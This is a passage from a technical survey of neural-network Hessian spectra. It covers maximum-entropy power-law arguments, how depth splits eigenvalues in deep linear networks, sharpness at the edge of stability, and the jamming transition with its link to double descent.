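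Attach a multiplier a to the first constraint and α to the second, and set the derivative with respect to ρ to zero:

−ln ρ − 1 − a − α ln λ = 0, so ρ(λ) = Cλ^(−α).

The constraint on the average of ln λ fixes the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum. The logarithms of the eigenvalues add up to the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, and the region where the loss stays below a small threshold is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to one over the square root of that determinant.

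Neither p, N nor K appears in the calculation. The exponent depends only on m and the cutoff:

α = 1 + 1/(m − ln λ_c).

Xie and colleagues also used this formula to fit the exponent, replacing m with the measured average. The theory therefore has one free parameter, which they set by fitting. It does not predict that s should be close to 1, the value they often observed, or explain why the power law disappears at width 30 or at a batch size of 768.

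Overparameterisation makes the argument harder to apply. When p exceeds NK, G always has eigenvalues that are exactly zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the average of ln λ does not exist. The argument can then apply only to the nonzero eigenvalues of G, and to the Hessian only if R turns the zeros into small positive values. Fitting only the top 1,000 eigenvalues avoids the problem, but it leaves out the part of the spectrum that overparameterisation is known to change.

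The principle also gives different distributions for different constraints. Fixing the average of λ instead of ln λ gives an exponential distribution, fixing both gives a power law with an exponential cut-off, and fixing the average and variance of ln λ gives a log-normal. All three are on Clauset and colleagues' list of common alternatives, so the argument for a power law depends on having a good reason to fix only the average of ln λ.

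Xie and colleagues applied the same idea to proteins, which have nothing corresponding to a training set. They modelled each of 9,166 proteins as a network of springs connecting nearby amino acids, and computed the second derivatives of its elastic energy. They examined the reciprocals of the eigenvalues, because heat moves a protein most along its softest directions. Every protein passed the KS test on the top tenth of its spectrum, with an average s of 1.045. Their example, a haemoglobin molecule, had a distance of 0.0145. Xie and colleagues compare proteins with overparameterised networks because both have many dimensions. But high dimension is a different condition from p > NK, because a protein has no constraints to fit. If the parallel holds, it is evidence that a power law can arise without overparameterisation in any of the three senses.

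### An argument that does use overparameterisation

*Overparameterization and the Power Law Paradigm*, a workshop talk by Hodgkinson (2023), makes a related argument about the ratio of parameters to data, using the neural tangent kernel matrix JJᵀ. J contains the first derivatives of the outputs on all training examples, with one row per output per example and p columns, so JJᵀ has NK rows and JᵀJ has p. The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and under squared loss JᵀJ is N times G. Hodgkinson's examples of overparameterised models, which include ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, all have p > NK.

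The talk gives a bound on the test error of models that fit their training data exactly. For a model with a single output, the bound grows with

ln(regulariser) + curvature + (1/N) ln det(JJᵀ),

where the regulariser measures the size or complexity of the solution and the curvature term comes from the shape of the set of exact solutions. The last term is the average of ln λ over the N eigenvalues of JJᵀ, the same quantity as in the maximum-entropy argument. It is finite only if JJᵀ has no zero eigenvalues, which requires p to be at least N, or NK with several outputs. For the kernel matrix, then, overparameterisation removes the problem that it creates for JᵀJ and G. Hodgkinson states that when the model is overparameterised, the maximum-entropy spectrum is a power law, and cites Xie and colleagues for the result.

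The two power laws concern opposite ends of the spectrum, so support for one is not support for the other. Hodgkinson's describes how the density behaves as λ approaches zero, while Xie and colleagues tested the largest eigenvalues. For ResNet-18, the kernel matrix for CIFAR-10 can have 500,000 nonzero eigenvalues, whereas the KS test used the top 50 eigenvalues of the Hessian.

By 2025 the power law near zero had given way to a different shape. Hodgkinson and colleagues computed the kernel matrices of VGG11, ResNet-9 and ResNet-18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, before and after training. The smallest eigenvalues followed an inverse gamma law, in which a factor e^(−b/λ) cuts off the density near zero. They also replaced the maximum-entropy step with a model of training. In this model the optimiser lowers the expected loss but pays a penalty, scaled by a "temperature", for moving away from the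 initial distribution. Solving it for three kinds of matrix, which they call feature matrices (last-layer activations, the tangent kernel and the Hessian), suggested a common form for the probability of a trained matrix M:

q(M) ∝ (det M)^(−a) e^(−b·tr(ΣM⁻¹)) π(M).

Here π is the distribution before training, Σ depends on the labels, and a and b are positive constants set by the model and the optimiser. The determinant factor makes large eigenvalues unlikely, and the exponential factor makes very small ones unlikely. M must be invertible, so if M is the kernel matrix late in training, p must again be at least NK. If M is the Hessian, which has p rows, it can have no zero eigenvalues, but overparameterisation makes zero eigenvalues more likely.

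Whether the tail is a power law depends on how strongly the eigenvalues repel each other. Hodgkinson and colleagues multiply the probability by |λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/n) for every pair of the n eigenvalues. Consider an eigenvalue x far above all the others. The determinant contributes x^(−a) and each of the others contributes about x^(κ/n), or x^κ in total, so the density falls as x^(−(a − κ)), a power law. In their notation, the exponent is

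α = 1 + (κ/2)(1/c − 1),

where c, which lies between 0 and 1, is the size ratio of the Marchenko-Pastur law that underlies the model. With c = ½, the exponent is 3 at κ = 4, 2 at κ = 2 and 1.5 at κ = 1. An exponent of 2 corresponds to s = 1, close to what Xie and colleagues measured. As κ grows without limit, the power law disappears and the model reduces to the Marchenko-Pastur law.

Hodgkinson and colleagues interpret a small κ as a sign that the architecture restricts the directions the eigenvectors can take. In their account, a power law depends on structure in the matrix, and p > NK only ensures that the kernel matrix is invertible. This could in principle explain why a linear and a ReLU network with the same number of parameters have different spectra, but that would require estimating κ for each network.

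It competes with three older explanations of heavy-tailed spectra. The first is that the matrix entries are themselves heavy-tailed, but Hodgkinson and colleagues note that the entries of trained weight matrices are not. The second is the Kesten mechanism, in which random multiplications repeated over many training steps occasionally produce very large values. This mechanism also predicts heavy-tailed entries. The third is that the network inherits a power law from the covariance of the data. If the data alone determined the tail, different architectures trained on the same dataset should have similar exponents. But in Xie and colleagues' results on the full MNIST set, LeNet had an exponent of 1.991 and the two-layer network one of 2.209, a gap of more than four standard errors if the fits are taken at face value.

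Both groups found that small batches favour heavy tails, Hodgkinson and colleagues in the spectra of weight matrices and Xie and colleagues in the spectrum of the Hessian. Hodgkinson and colleagues trained a small version of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10. With batches of 1,000, 800 and 250, the spectra matched a Marchenko-Pastur law, with or without outliers. With batches of 100, 50 and 5, they had heavy tails, and the fitted κ fell as the batches shrank. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, LeNet's Hessian spectrum followed a power law up to a batch size of 640. Neither group varied the number of parameters, examples or classes in these experiments.

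## Depth as a cause of outlier eigenvalues

Most comparisons so far changed the width, the data or the batch size, and where depth varied, the number of parameters usually did too. Deep linear networks allow a cleaner test, because extra layers do not let them represent new functions and theorists can calculate their Hessian eigenvalues exactly. In *Depth, Not Data*, Deng, Liao and colleagues use such networks to argue that depth alone can split the nonzero eigenvalues into two groups, contrary to the view that the data determine the outliers.

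A chain of single weights shows how depth enters. It extends the earlier two-parameter example, in which the output was a times b times the input. Let the output be w₁w₂⋯w_L times the input, with one training example whose input and target are both 1. At a perfect fit the weights multiply to 1 and R is zero. The derivative of the output with respect to w_l is then 1/w_l, so G has a single nonzero eigenvalue,

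1/w₁² + 1/w₂² + … + 1/w_L².

If every weight is 1, this equals L. Each layer changes the output in its own way, and the layers' contributions to the curvature add up.

### Two groups in a ratio of L

Deng and colleagues extend this to full weight matrices, with d inputs, K outputs and squared loss averaged over the whole data distribution, so the network is not overparameterised by count. They assume that:

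- the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and with variance 1
- the target is a linear rule of rank r, which passes r input directions on to r output directions at full strength and ignores the rest
- every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of d and K
- the weights start balanced between layers and aligned with the target's directions
- the step size is below 1/L, and lower still if the initial weights are large.

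Under these conditions, training changes only the singular values, or gains, which set how strongly each layer transmits each direction, and never rotates the weight matrices. The r useful gains in every layer converge to 1. As the error vanishes, so does R, and the Hessian's spectrum becomes that of G.

The nonzero eigenvalues of G are also those of a smaller matrix with dK rows, one for each pair of an input direction and an output direction. The eigenvalue for a pair measures how easily small weight changes can alter the link between the two. To alter it through layer l, the layers below must carry the input direction up to l, and the layers above must carry the result on to the output direction. That leaves four cases:

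- **The network uses both directions.** Any of the L layers can make the change, and each contributes a curvature of 1, so the eigenvalue is L.
- **It ignores the input direction but uses the output direction.** Only the first layer receives that input, so the eigenvalue is 1.
- **It uses the input direction but not the output direction.** Only the last layer can write to that output, so the eigenvalue is again 1.
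- **It uses neither.** No single layer can create the link, and the eigenvalue is 0.

Deng and colleagues tested this on a network with 10 inputs, 16 outputs, hidden layers of 20 units and a target of rank 4. The predicted counts are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs with eigenvalue L and 4 × 6 + 12 × 4 = 72 with eigenvalue 1. Training produced 16 dominant and 72 smaller eigenvalues at both L = 2 and L = 3. The dominant eigenvalues were about 2 times the smaller ones at L = 2 and about 3 times at L = 3.

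All the other eigenvalues are zero. The Hessian has one eigenvalue for each of the network's p parameters, so p − 88 of them are zero. With two weight matrices, p is 10 × 20 + 20 × 16 = 520, and each further hidden layer adds 20 × 20 = 400. Deng and colleagues count 72 zeros in their appendix, but that is the number for the 160-row matrix of pairs.

| Depth L | Parameters p | Eigenvalues equal to L | Eigenvalues equal to 1 | Eigenvalues equal to 0 |
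|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 520 | 16 | 72 | 432 |
| 3 | 920 | 16 | 72 | 832 |
| 7 | 2,520 | 16 | 72 | 2,432 |

If the useful gains differ from one another, each group spreads out. The groups stay apart as long as the largest useful gain in a layer is less than L^(1/(2(L − 1))) times the smallest. This factor is 1.41 at L = 2 and 1.18 at L = 7. The condition does not set the ratio, which settles at L because training drives all the useful gains to 1.

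Deng and colleagues also applied a tanh function after each layer and varied L from 2 to 7. The nonzero eigenvalues again split into two groups, and the ratio of the group averages stayed close to L. The average of the dominant group grew linearly with depth, while that of the smaller group hardly changed. This is evidence that the effect persists with a mild nonlinearity. It is weaker evidence for ReLU networks, where units switch off for some inputs and block the paths that the argument relies on. The data were also still synthetic and whitened.

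### How depth changes the rank

In *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, the rank formula for G in linear networks with full-rank weights (the normal case after random initialisation) does not contain L. Let d now be the rank of the input covariance, m the smallest of d, K and the hidden widths, and M the total number of hidden units. The formula is then m(d + K − m), so depth matters only if an added layer is narrower than m. For the whole Hessian, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann proved an upper bound, and direct computation showed that the exact rank is slightly lower:

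m(d + K) + 2mM − Lm².

The number of zero eigenvalues then equals the number of parameters left after removing m units from every layer, including the input and output. Inserting a hidden layer of width w between two hidden layers of the same width adds w² parameters, which raises the rank by 2mw − m² and the number of zero eigenvalues by (w − m)².

In the example, m is 10, so each extra layer adds 400 parameters, 300 nonzero eigenvalues and 100 zeros. With random initial weights, the Hessian has 460 nonzero eigenvalues at L = 2 and 760 at L = 3. G accounts for 160 of them at either depth, and R for the rest. R vanishes once the network fits the target. The spectrum of a deep linear network early in training therefore depends much more on depth than one would expect from the final count of 88.

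The rank of G falls from 160 to 88 because the target needs only four of the ten available gains. A version of the formula that allows weights of lower rank gives 10 × 4 + 16 × 4 − 4 × 4 = 88. The six unneeded gains approach zero very slowly, however, because a gain of size λ shrinks by only ηλ^(2L − 1) per step, where η is the step size. The corresponding eigenvalues of G therefore fall as 1/t after t steps, while the error in the useful directions falls exponentially. If the unneeded gains start above zero, an exact rank calculation gives 160 at any finite time, but a measurement that ignores tiny eigenvalues eventually gives 88.

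Far fewer Hessian eigenvalues are guaranteed to be exactly zero in nonlinear networks than in linear ones. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann proved that the Hessian at a minimum has at least one zero eigenvalue per active hidden unit. This matches the flat direction that comes from rescaling a ReLU unit's weights. They found the same pattern numerically in deeper networks, so an extra layer of 20 units should give at least about 20 zeros, compared with 100 in the linear case. Even so, in a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, they reconstructed the Hessian with an error of 0.002 per cent using only as many eigenvectors as the Hessian's rank in the corresponding linear network.

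### What the data still decide

The title *Depth, Not Data* overstates the theorem. Deng and colleagues accept that unbalanced data can also split the spectrum, and claim only that the split can occur without such data. Even in their setting, the data determine how many eigenvalues fall into each group, because r is a property of the target. If the target uses every input and output direction, so that r = d = K, all K² nonzero eigenvalues equal L and there is no group of smaller eigenvalues at any depth.

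They also use "bulk" differently from work on trained networks, applying it to the eigenvalues equal to 1 and setting the zeros aside. In the usual sense, the bulk at L = 2 is the 432 zeros, and all 88 nonzero eigenvalues are separated from it. Depth therefore divides the large eigenvalues into two levels, while redundant parameters create the gap between them and zero. Two flat levels cannot form a straight line on log-log axes, which may help explain why a four-layer linear network failed the power-law test.

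The 2026 paper by Singh and colleagues that gave the formula linking sharpness to the largest class share approaches the problem from the data side. They also study balanced linear networks with whitened inputs, but on a finite training set with any labels. Let a be the variance of the inputs and σᵢ the gain for direction i, which is the same in every layer. The eigenvalues are

λᵢⱼ = a · Σ_l σᵢ^(2(L − l)) σⱼ^(2(l − 1)), summed over the layers l = 1, …, L.

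With a = 1, four gains of 1 and the rest zero, this gives L, 1 and 0 in exactly the cases above. The two results therefore agree on the values, and Deng and colleagues analysed the special case in which all the useful gains are equal. The results differ only in the count, because Singh and colleagues let i and j run only up to the smallest layer size. In the example this would omit 24 of the 72 eigenvalues equal to 1.

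In classification, the labels determine the gains. If class i makes up a share αᵢ of the examples, a = 1 and the network fits every label exactly, then σᵢ^(2L) = αᵢ. With ten equal classes and L = 2, 100 eigenvalues lie at 0.63 and a smaller group lies at 0.32, so the two values have the expected ratio of 2.

If one class has half the examples and the other nine share the rest equally, the 100 dominant eigenvalues spread out, with one at 1.41, 18 at 0.94 and 81 at 0.47. The group of smaller eigenvalues splits into values of 0.71 and 0.24, and the two groups overlap because 0.71 is larger than most of the dominant eigenvalues. At L = 7 they separate again, but only slightly, with the lowest dominant eigenvalue at 0.59 and the highest of the others at 0.55. Whether a gap is visible therefore depends on both class balance and depth.

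Depth also raises the sharpness by less than the ratio of L between the two groups of eigenvalues suggests. By the same formula, with ten equal classes, the sharpness rises by about half, from 0.63 at L = 2 to 0.97 at L = 7. Much of the increase in the ratio comes from the smaller eigenvalues, which fall from 0.32 to 0.14.

The factor of L depends on interactions between layers. Singh and colleagues showed that the sharpness of a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs of variance 1 is the sum of the squares of the two layers' largest gains. An earlier analysis, which treated the Hessian as a separate block for each layer, gave only the larger of the two squares. Singh and colleagues compared both predictions with the measured top eigenvalue on whitened MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the sum became increasingly accurate as training progressed. A layer-by-layer approximation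 would therefore miss this effect of depth.

Whitening the inputs matters even more. For any inputs, Singh and colleagues proved that the sharpness of a balanced network lies between a‖W‖^(2(L − 1)) and L times that value, where ‖W‖ is the largest gain in a layer and a is now the variance along the inputs' most variable direction. In a two-layer test, the sharpness was close to the upper limit for whitened data and to the lower limit for the original data. This is probably because real images vary most along a few directions, while the network needs its largest gains along directions where they vary little, so the layers' contributions no longer peak in the same direction. On real images, the factor of L can therefore largely disappear.

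### Sharpness during training

Depth can still affect the largest Hessian eigenvalue, or sharpness, of networks trained on real images by changing how far it rises during training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at each step. They found that sharpness tends to keep rising while it is below 2/η, where η is the step size, and called this progressive sharpening. When they trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 by gradient flow, the path that gradient descent would take with infinitely small steps, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

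With practical step sizes, the sharpness reaches 2/η first. It then hovers at or just above that value, and the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods. On a purely quadratic loss, training would diverge instead. Cohen and colleagues named this regime of hovering sharpness the edge of stability.

Cohen and colleagues also found that sharpening is weaker in shallow networks, in very wide ones and on easy tasks. In *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, Yoo, Song and Yun (2025) found that, with gradient flow and squared loss, deeper networks of the same width sharpened more, as did networks trained on larger subsets of CIFAR-10. The effect of width was less consistent, and Cohen and colleagues' trend of weaker sharpening in very wide networks did not clearly hold under squared loss.

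To explain the two trends, Yoo and colleagues solved a linear network with a single unit in each hidden layer. Its behaviour depends on the "dataset difficulty" Q, the squared length of the shortest weight vector with which a one-layer linear model fits all the labels. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and the layers are balanced. The L layers must multiply to a total length of √Q, so each has length Q^(1/(2L)). At a perfect fit, the sharpness is then at most

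a · Q^(1 − 1/L) + (L − 1) · Q^(−1/L),

where a is again the variance along the inputs' most variable direction. The first layer contributes the first term and the other L − 1 layers the second. On raw images the first term is far larger, so it serves as the predicted sharpness. For pictures of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, Yoo and colleagues calculated these averages:

| Examples N | Difficulty Q | Predicted sharpness, L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 5 |
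|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 365 | 283 | 231 |
| 300 | 1.70 | 1,017 | 1,111 | 1,193 |
| 1,000 | 44.4 | 5,243 | 9,876 | 16,391 |

Depth raises the predicted sharpness when Q is above 1 and lowers it when Q is below 1. Q grows with the number of examples because the network must fit more labels using directions in which the images barely vary, which takes large weights. This comes from dividing by small eigenvalues, which also produced the peak in test error in linear regression. For L = 5 and N = 1,000, the first term is 16,391 and the second, which contains the factor L − 1, is 1.87. So on these images almost all of the depth effect comes from the exponent of Q rather than from adding up curvature across layers.

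Yoo and colleagues then trained wider fully connected networks, 50 times per setting on random two-class subsets. Predicted and measured sharpness had a correlation of 0.99 for a five-layer linear network on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 for a four-layer tanh network on images of house numbers, though the absolute values did not match exactly. As predicted, the depth effect also reversed direction between 100 and 300 examples. These results support the model fairly well, but only for two-class problems with at most 1,000 examples.

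Singh and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about dataset size. In their theory, the sharpness of a balanced solution does not depend on N, and they confirmed this with 4,000, 7,000 and 10,000 examples. They noted the disagreement with Cohen and colleagues and suggested that the optimiser's behaviour might explain it. Yoo and colleagues' formula offers a simpler explanation. Singh and colleagues whitened the inputs at every sample size, which makes Q equal to 1/a for labels of +1 and −1, regardless of N. The bound then becomes L · a^(1/L), which matches Singh and colleagues' formula for such labels. Q is not fixed in this way for raw images, so both Q and the sharpness can grow with N.

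### How the step size can hide an effect of depth

A shared step size, the possible confounder in the width experiment, can also give networks of different depths the same largest eigenvalue, even if gradient flow would have taken them to very different values. Take the predictions for 1,000 examples, 5,243 at L = 2 and 16,391 at L = 5:

- With a step size of 0.0001 the limit is 20,000, and both networks can reach their own values, a ratio of about 3.1.
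- With a step size of 0.0002 the limit is 10,000. The deeper network stops there and the ratio falls to about 1.9.
- With a step size of 0.001 the limit is 2,000, and both end up near it.

The third comparison measures only the step size, so it would show no effect of depth even if depth had one. Cohen and colleagues showed that sharpness still tends to rise while the step size is limiting it. They trained a network with a step size of 2/200 until its sharpness settled near 200, then cut the step size to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near 300.

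A fair test of depth therefore needs either gradient flow or step sizes small enough that no network reaches the limit. Deng and colleagues' theorem meets this requirement because its step size is below 1/L, which puts the limit above 2L, at least twice the final sharpness of L. The other training settings must also match. With Polyak momentum, which adds a share β of the previous step to each new one, the limit is (2 + 2β)/η. At η = 0.01 this is 200 without momentum and 380 with β = 0.9. Small random batches hold the sharpness below these limits, at no fixed level. Under cross-entropy, the sharpness also drops at the end of training as the network becomes confident, so comparing final values can miss a difference in the peaks.

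A large step size cannot push the sharpness arbitrarily low. In the chain of single weights, the sum of the 1/w_l² terms is smallest when all the weights are equal, so a perfect fit always has a sharpness of at least L. With L = 5, no step size above 0.4 can settle on one. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) gives the corresponding minimum for networks that add up the outputs of H parallel chains of weight matrices:

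L · H^(2/L − 1) · s^(2 − 2/L),

where s is the largest singular value of the target. At L = 4 and s = 1, a single chain has a minimum sharpness of 4, and four parallel chains halve it to 2. At L = 2, extra chains make no difference.

In nonlinear classifiers, training with large steps can remove the effect of depth on the largest eigenvalues. *Flatland* (2026) proves that, under squared loss averaged over the K outputs, the sharpness is at least 2/K for any network whose last layer has bias terms. Shifting a bias moves one output by the same amount for every example, so the curvature in that direction depends only on the loss. With training methods that take large steps, the K largest eigenvalues all equalled 2/K in a convolutional network on EMNIST (handwritten characters) and a 34-layer ResNet on house numbers. The sharpness of a VGG11 on CIFAR-100 stayed slightly above this bound. At the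 bound, the number and size of the largest eigenvalues depend on the number of classes, not the number of layers.

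## The spectrum where a network stops being able to fit its data

Most of the networks compared so far were far from the interpolation threshold. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) studied the threshold in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*. They argued that a fully connected classifier stops being able to fit its data in much the same way as a box of ellipse-shaped particles runs out of room. The analogy gives limits on where the threshold can lie and a prediction for the Hessian spectrum there.

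### Training examples as overlapping particles

Jamming is the point at which a loose collection of particles becomes a rigid solid. In one model, soft particles repel each other only when they overlap, and they move to lower their energy. At low density they find an arrangement without overlaps, where the energy is zero. Above a critical density, some overlaps remain however the particles move, so the energy is positive and the packing is rigid.

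The network in the analogy has one output f, so K = 1, and sorts inputs into two classes with labels y = ±1. Geiger and colleagues trained it with the quadratic hinge loss,

L = (1/N) Σₙ ½ max(0, Δₙ)², where Δₙ = ½ − yₙ f(xₙ).

An example is satisfied if its output is on the correct side of zero by at least the margin of ½, so it adds nothing to the loss. Otherwise it is unsatisfied. An example with label +1 and output 0.2 is correctly classified but unsatisfied, with Δ = 0.3.

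The parameters correspond to the particles' positions, each unsatisfied example to an overlapping pair, the loss to the energy, and N/p to the density. The hinge loss can reach exactly zero at finite weights, which makes a sharp threshold possible. It also works in practice. On a strong CIFAR-10 network, Geiger and colleagues measured test errors of 3.61, 3.65 and 3.82 per cent in three runs with the hinge loss, compared with 3.72 per cent with cross-entropy.

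### The counting argument

Let u be the number of unsatisfied examples. Satisfied examples contribute no curvature, so both parts of the Hessian are sums over the unsatisfied ones only:

G = (1/N) Σ ∇fₙ ∇fₙᵀ and R = −(1/N) Σ yₙ Δₙ ∇²fₙ.

Each term of G has rank 1, so the rank of G is at most u, which can be far below N.

The upper limit on u comes from counting equations. As a network that is too small to fit its data gains parameters, its final loss approaches zero at a size p*. There Δₙ tends to zero for every example that is still unsatisfied, so the p parameters must solve u equations at once. Each equation normally removes one dimension from the set of solutions, so a solution normally exists only if u ≤ p.

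The lower limit comes from stability. Suppose that R has n₋ negative eigenvalues. G is flat in at least p − u directions. If u were smaller than n₋, these flat directions and the directions in which R curves downwards would together need more than p dimensions, so they would have to share at least one direction. Along it G would contribute nothing and R would be negative, so the loss would fall and the network would not be at a minimum. Hence

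n₋ ≤ u ≤ p.

R shrinks to zero at the threshold because every Δₙ does, but the share of its eigenvalues that are negative, C₀ = n₋/p, does not shrink with it. Since u cannot exceed N, training can get stuck at a positive loss only if p ≤ N/C₀. In a larger network, there are too few examples to create a minimum with positive loss.

For spheres, the matrix corresponding to R has only negative eigenvalues. If one of two touching spheres moves sideways, the distance between their centres grows, by Pythagoras's theorem, so the overlap can only shrink. Hence n₋ = p and u must equal p. Rotating an ellipse, however, can increase its overlap with a neighbour, so R also has positive eigenvalues and the packing can jam with u < p. Neural networks resemble ellipses in this respect, as the two-parameter example showed.

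### Why about half the eigenvalues of R are negative

Geiger and colleagues argued that C₀ is ½ at any depth for ReLU networks. Reversing the sign of the last layer's weights reverses the sign of the output. Second derivatives that involve no last-layer weight therefore change sign, while those that involve one stay the same. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix are the negatives of the original ones. With random labels, both signs of the last layer are equally likely, so the output is equally likely to curve up or down. If the errors are independent of the output's second derivatives, R then has a symmetric spectrum. That independence is an assumption, but the measured spectra of R were symmetric on random data and MNIST. For tanh networks, the measured share of negative eigenvalues was about 0.43.

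The lower limit of p/2 needs a correction for ReLU networks, because their loss can have a V-shaped crease where a unit's input is exactly zero for some training example. The crease can hold the parameters in place even if the smooth surface on either side curves downwards. Geiger and colleagues found creases in about 0.21p to 0.25p directions at the threshold, which lowers the limit to about p/4.

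For 10,000 examples, the limits work out as follows:

| Case | Smallest possible u/p | Largest p at which training can get stuck |
|---|---|---|
| R entirely negative, as for spheres | 1 | 10,000 |
| tanh network | 0.43 | about 23,300 |
| ReLU network, ignoring kinks | 0.5 | 20,000 |
| ReLU network, allowing for kinks | 0.25 | 40,000 |

These are upper bounds, and the actual threshold is much lower. On random data, Geiger and colleagues found that ReLU networks stopped fitting at 2.8 to 2.9 examples per parameter. For 10,000 examples, that gives p* ≈ 3,500 parameters, less than a tenth of the bound. Just below this size, about 2,600 of the examples would be unsatisfied, since they measured u ≈ 0.75p.

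The bounds also assume that every parameter has an independent effect on the network's output. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit has one redundant parameter, because rescaling its outgoing weights can cancel a rescaling of its incoming weights. Geiger and colleagues found no other redundancy in networks with sensible initial weights. In a deep linear network, nearly all the parameters are redundant, since a network with d inputs has at most d + 1 effective parameters, however deep or wide it is.

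### The spectrum on each side

Above the threshold, every example satisfies its margin and the hinge loss is flat around the trained weights. G and R are then both zero, so the Hessian has no outliers and no bulk of small nonzero eigenvalues. The informative spectra come from networks slightly too small to fit the data.

For these networks, the spectrum of G consists of a spike of p − u eigenvalues at exactly zero, a gap, and a continuous band of positive eigenvalues. The Marchenko-Pastur law from linear regression shows why there is a gap. If the gradients of the u unsatisfied examples were independent random vectors with u = 0.75p, the ratio of parameters to unsatisfied examples would be 1.33. Under the law, a quarter of the eigenvalues would be zero and the rest would lie between 0.024 and 4.64. If u equalled p, as for spheres, the lower edge would reach zero, and both the spike and the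 gap would disappear. Real gradients are not independent, so these numbers are only an illustration.

At the threshold for random data, p is about a third of N, so a rank bound that counts all the examples does not force G to have any zero eigenvalues. About a quarter of its eigenvalues are still zero, because satisfied examples contribute nothing to G.

R blurs this structure as the loss rises. The loss is an average of squared Δ values, so near the threshold a typical Δ is proportional to √L, and so are the eigenvalues of R. When Geiger and colleagues divided the eigenvalues of R by √L, the curves from ten runs with different losses coincided. In the full Hessian, R spreads the spike at zero into a hump whose width also grows as √L. Further below the threshold, more examples are unsatisfied, the rank of G rises towards p, and the gap narrows.

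Kinks also make negative eigenvalues an unreliable sign that a ReLU network needs more training. About 10 per cent of the Hessian eigenvalues of the ReLU networks were negative at the end of training. A tanh network, which has no kinks, had 11 negative eigenvalues after 10 million steps and six after 100 million, the most negative of which was about −0.000004. This network had 2,232 parameters and was trained on 11,000 random examples. Its Hessian spectrum had two peaks but no clear gap, and Geiger and colleagues expected a gap only at a lower loss, where R is smaller.

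### Tests on random data and handwritten digits

The random data were points on a sphere with labels chosen by coin flip. Geiger and colleagues located the threshold by starting with a network wide enough to fit every example, then narrowing it at fixed depth until training failed. To study the jump in u, they fixed the network at about 8,000 parameters and varied N. The ratio u/p was zero below 2.8 examples per parameter and exceeded 0.7 above 2.9. In between, the networks were still changing after 10 million steps, as one would expect because training slows down near a critical point.

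The measurements of u/p fell on a single curve with almost no scatter when plotted against the loss instead of N/p. This curve jumped to a finite value as soon as the loss became positive. The number of misclassified examples rose smoothly from zero, because most examples that first miss the margin are still classified correctly. A plot of training accuracy could therefore make the transition look gradual.

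For MNIST, Geiger and colleagues sorted digits into odd and even and reduced each image to the ten directions in which the images vary most. A network with five hidden layers and 3,900 parameters showed the same jump, but to u/p ≈ 0.5 instead of about 0.7. G had the same spike, gap and band, and R was again symmetric. The data therefore affected the value of u/p at the threshold but not the shape of the spectrum. Fitting the images also took far fewer parameters than fitting random data, and the difference grew with N. They left open whether p* for real images grows more slowly than N or eventually stops growing.

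In these experiments, depth had almost no effect on how many examples a network could fit per parameter, although it can raise the largest eigenvalues. Networks with two, three and five hidden layers stopped fitting random data at about the same number of parameters. On MNIST, networks with one, three and five hidden layers also had similar thresholds to one another, especially with many examples.

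That result seems to be specific to fully connected networks. In a comparison that covered convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that adding parameters through depth raised the number of examples a network could fit by more than adding the same number through width. The advantage of depth also held with random labels, which is hard to explain by Geiger and colleagues' earlier suggestion that depth might help only in architectures that exploit structure in the data.

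The two groups also disagree about how many random labels a network can fit. Fully connected networks fitted almost three per parameter in the jamming experiments and fewer than one in the study by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues. The data may explain part of the gap, because Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used images, which they found harder to fit than random noise. The jamming experiments also trained networks for millions of full-batch steps, which may have brought them closer to their limit. Neither study tested these explanations against each other.

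### Why cross-entropy blurs the transition

Because cross-entropy never reaches zero, the outputs and weights of a network that classifies every example correctly keep growing as long as training continues. Every example keeps contributing to G, so the number of contributing examples cannot jump. In the analogy, this corresponds to particles that repel each other at any distance.

With cross-entropy there is still a threshold, the size of the smallest network that classifies every example correctly, but its measured value depends on the training time. With short training, none of the networks Geiger and colleagues tried fitted large random datasets. With a million steps, p* became nearly linear in N, close to the results for the hinge loss. They expected the bound p* ≤ N/C₀ to hold for cross-entropy too, but not the predictions about the spectrum.

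Most of the measured Hessians in earlier sections come from cross-entropy training. In a narrow test, they would therefore not be expected to show a clean spike and gap at the threshold, and the disappearance of the power law in narrow networks need not be the same transition.

### The peak in test error

Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, studied the test error at the same point. They trained networks with five hidden layers on the odd-even MNIST task, using three training-set sizes of up to 50,000 images. As they added parameters, the test error fell, rose to a sharp peak and then slowly fell again (double descent). The peak came at a different network size for each training set, but the peaks lined up when they divided p by the p* for that set. The peak therefore follows the measured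 jamming threshold rather than the point p = N.

They also recorded the lowest test error each network reached during training. This curve had no peak, so stopping early would have removed the peak in final test error. Overfitting was strong only near the threshold and weak in much smaller and much larger networks.

*A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (Geiger, Petrini and Wyart, 2020) traced the peak to the size of the network's outputs. When p is just above p* and the overall size of the outputs is fixed, the largest margin the network can give every example is roughly proportional to p − p*. The hinge loss requires a fixed margin, so training has to enlarge the outputs by a factor proportional to 1/(p − p*). This also enlarges the outputs on new inputs, where they may be wrong. Early stopping, weight decay or noise from small batches keeps the outputs from growing this far.

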